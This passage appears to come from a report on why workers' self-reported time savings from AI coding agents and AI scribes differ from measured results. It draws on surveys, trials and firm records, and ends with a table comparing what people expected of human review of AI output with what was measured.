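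In a survey by the research organisation Epoch AI, workers revised 27% of AI outputs extensively and largely redid another 5%, but how much they edited was not consistently related to how much time they said they had saved. If workers subtracted editing time from their estimates, heavy editing should usually go with smaller savings. They may have ignored that time, or they may have edited most on large tasks where AI still saved a lot of time.

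People may also mistake less effort for less time. One of METR's developers said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% of the group kept using Cursor after the trial. This could plausibly explain their optimism, but the survey evidence for it is weak. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 51% of technical staff who used agents said that agents had reduced their mental load, and 31% said they had increased it. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." Reported changes in mental load had almost no correlation (0.11) with the hours people said they saved.

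People can also like a tool without believing that it saves much time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Although 86% were satisfied with it, about 60% reported saving less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied but reported saving only 30 minutes a week, while more than 100 reported saving over two hours and were neutral or dissatisfied. A company that asks staff only whether they are happy with an agent will learn little about how much time the agent saves.

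Some estimates are accurate for one part of a job but misleading about the whole. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, physicians held simulated appointments with and without an AI scribe. With the scribe, documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2% of the appointment, but total appointment time, including reviewing and editing the notes, was not significantly shorter. A physician could therefore correctly report spending much less time on documentation and still not have time to see more patients.

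Even when a tool saves time on average, people may not know whether it saves time for them. Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 physicians, 86.5% of whom thought a scribe had reduced their documentation time. Each 10-percentage-point increase in use was associated with a saving of about 30 seconds per scheduled hour. But the physicians who thought they had saved time were no more likely to have done so than the others.

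The person who uses the agent may also never see all the work it creates, because somebody else finds the errors later. Lijo contrasts a "stopwatch" view of saved time, which counts only the time until the worker hands over the result, with a "ledger" view, which includes what happens afterwards. In METR's first trial, developers spent 15 minutes per task on fixes after a colleague's review when they could use AI, and 9 minutes when they could not. The difference could be due to chance, but reviewers in other experiments were often confident in work that still contained errors, so agents probably do create later work that their users don't see.

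People also spend time on AI-generated material from their colleagues, which the question about hours saved in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* left out. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides better evidence of this from the work records of 718 firms. It compares firms that adopted AI at different times, which helps to separate the effect of AI from general trends. After firms adopted coding agents, developers became more productive at coding, but reviews took longer and received more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. As a result, the firms' software output rose by less than their coding productivity. A survey of the developers who write the code could easily pick up the productivity gain but miss the longer reviews.

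### When people underestimate the gain

Self-reports can also be too low. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early trial of GitHub Copilot in which programmers were asked to build a simple web server as fast as they could. According to Lobentanzer, those with Copilot finished in 56% less time but estimated that it had made them only about 35% more productive. If their estimate is taken literally, they underestimated the gain by more than the difference between 35% and 56%, because finishing in 56% less time means working more than twice as fast.

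The trial's confidence interval for the saving ran from 21% to 89%, so the estimates may have been closer to the true saving than they look. But the task also suited AI better than those in METR's trial. It was short and self-contained, and automatic tests showed when it was finished, whereas METR's developers had to fit the AI's code into a million lines of existing software and satisfy demanding colleagues.

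Computer logs can help check self-reports, but only if they record something useful. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of developers said that AI tools had made them more productive. Logs showed that the number of characters typed by AI users grew by 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users. This is consistent with the self-reports, but developers can type more without finishing more work, and the extra code may have needed extra review.

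Self-reports are most useful for facts people can observe, such as how many minutes they just spent checking a draft. They are much less reliable for the time AI saved, because people have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. An organisation could ask reviewers to log their time as they work, then compare the totals with the time other staff spent on similar tasks without the agent.

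### Expected and measured effects of review

Comparisons of expected and measured results are even harder to find for review itself. The developers in METR's study predicted the overall effect of AI tools, including the time spent checking, but did not separately predict the effect of checking. The table therefore sets some expectations beside measurements from different people and different kinds of work. Its last column marks the outcomes for which nobody appears to have measured both expectations and results.

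| Outcome | What people expect or believe | What researchers have measured | How firm the comparison is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Programmers were confident in most of the flawed code they submitted | They repaired 39% of the silent flaws | Fairly firm for individual reviewers on short tasks. **Nobody has measured both** for an organisation's error rate. |
| Safety | 69% of executives in Capgemini's survey planned to use human oversight at critical points to reduce the risks of agents | Testers rejected 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's simulation | **Nobody has measured both.** No trial has measured how much real harm approval prevents. |
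| Labour cost | METR's developers expected AI to save 24% of their time. Nearly three quarters of Capgemini's executives thought oversight was worth its cost. | Becker and colleagues measured a 19% increase in time, with about 9% of the time spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output | Firm that developers misjudged the tools of early 2025, but the size of the error is uncertain. **Nobody has measured both** for review alone. |
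| Completion time | 75% of executives in IBM's survey said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action | Chen and Stratton found that code reviews took longer after firms adopted agents | **Nobody has measured both.** The executives did not estimate how long each result waits for a reviewer. |
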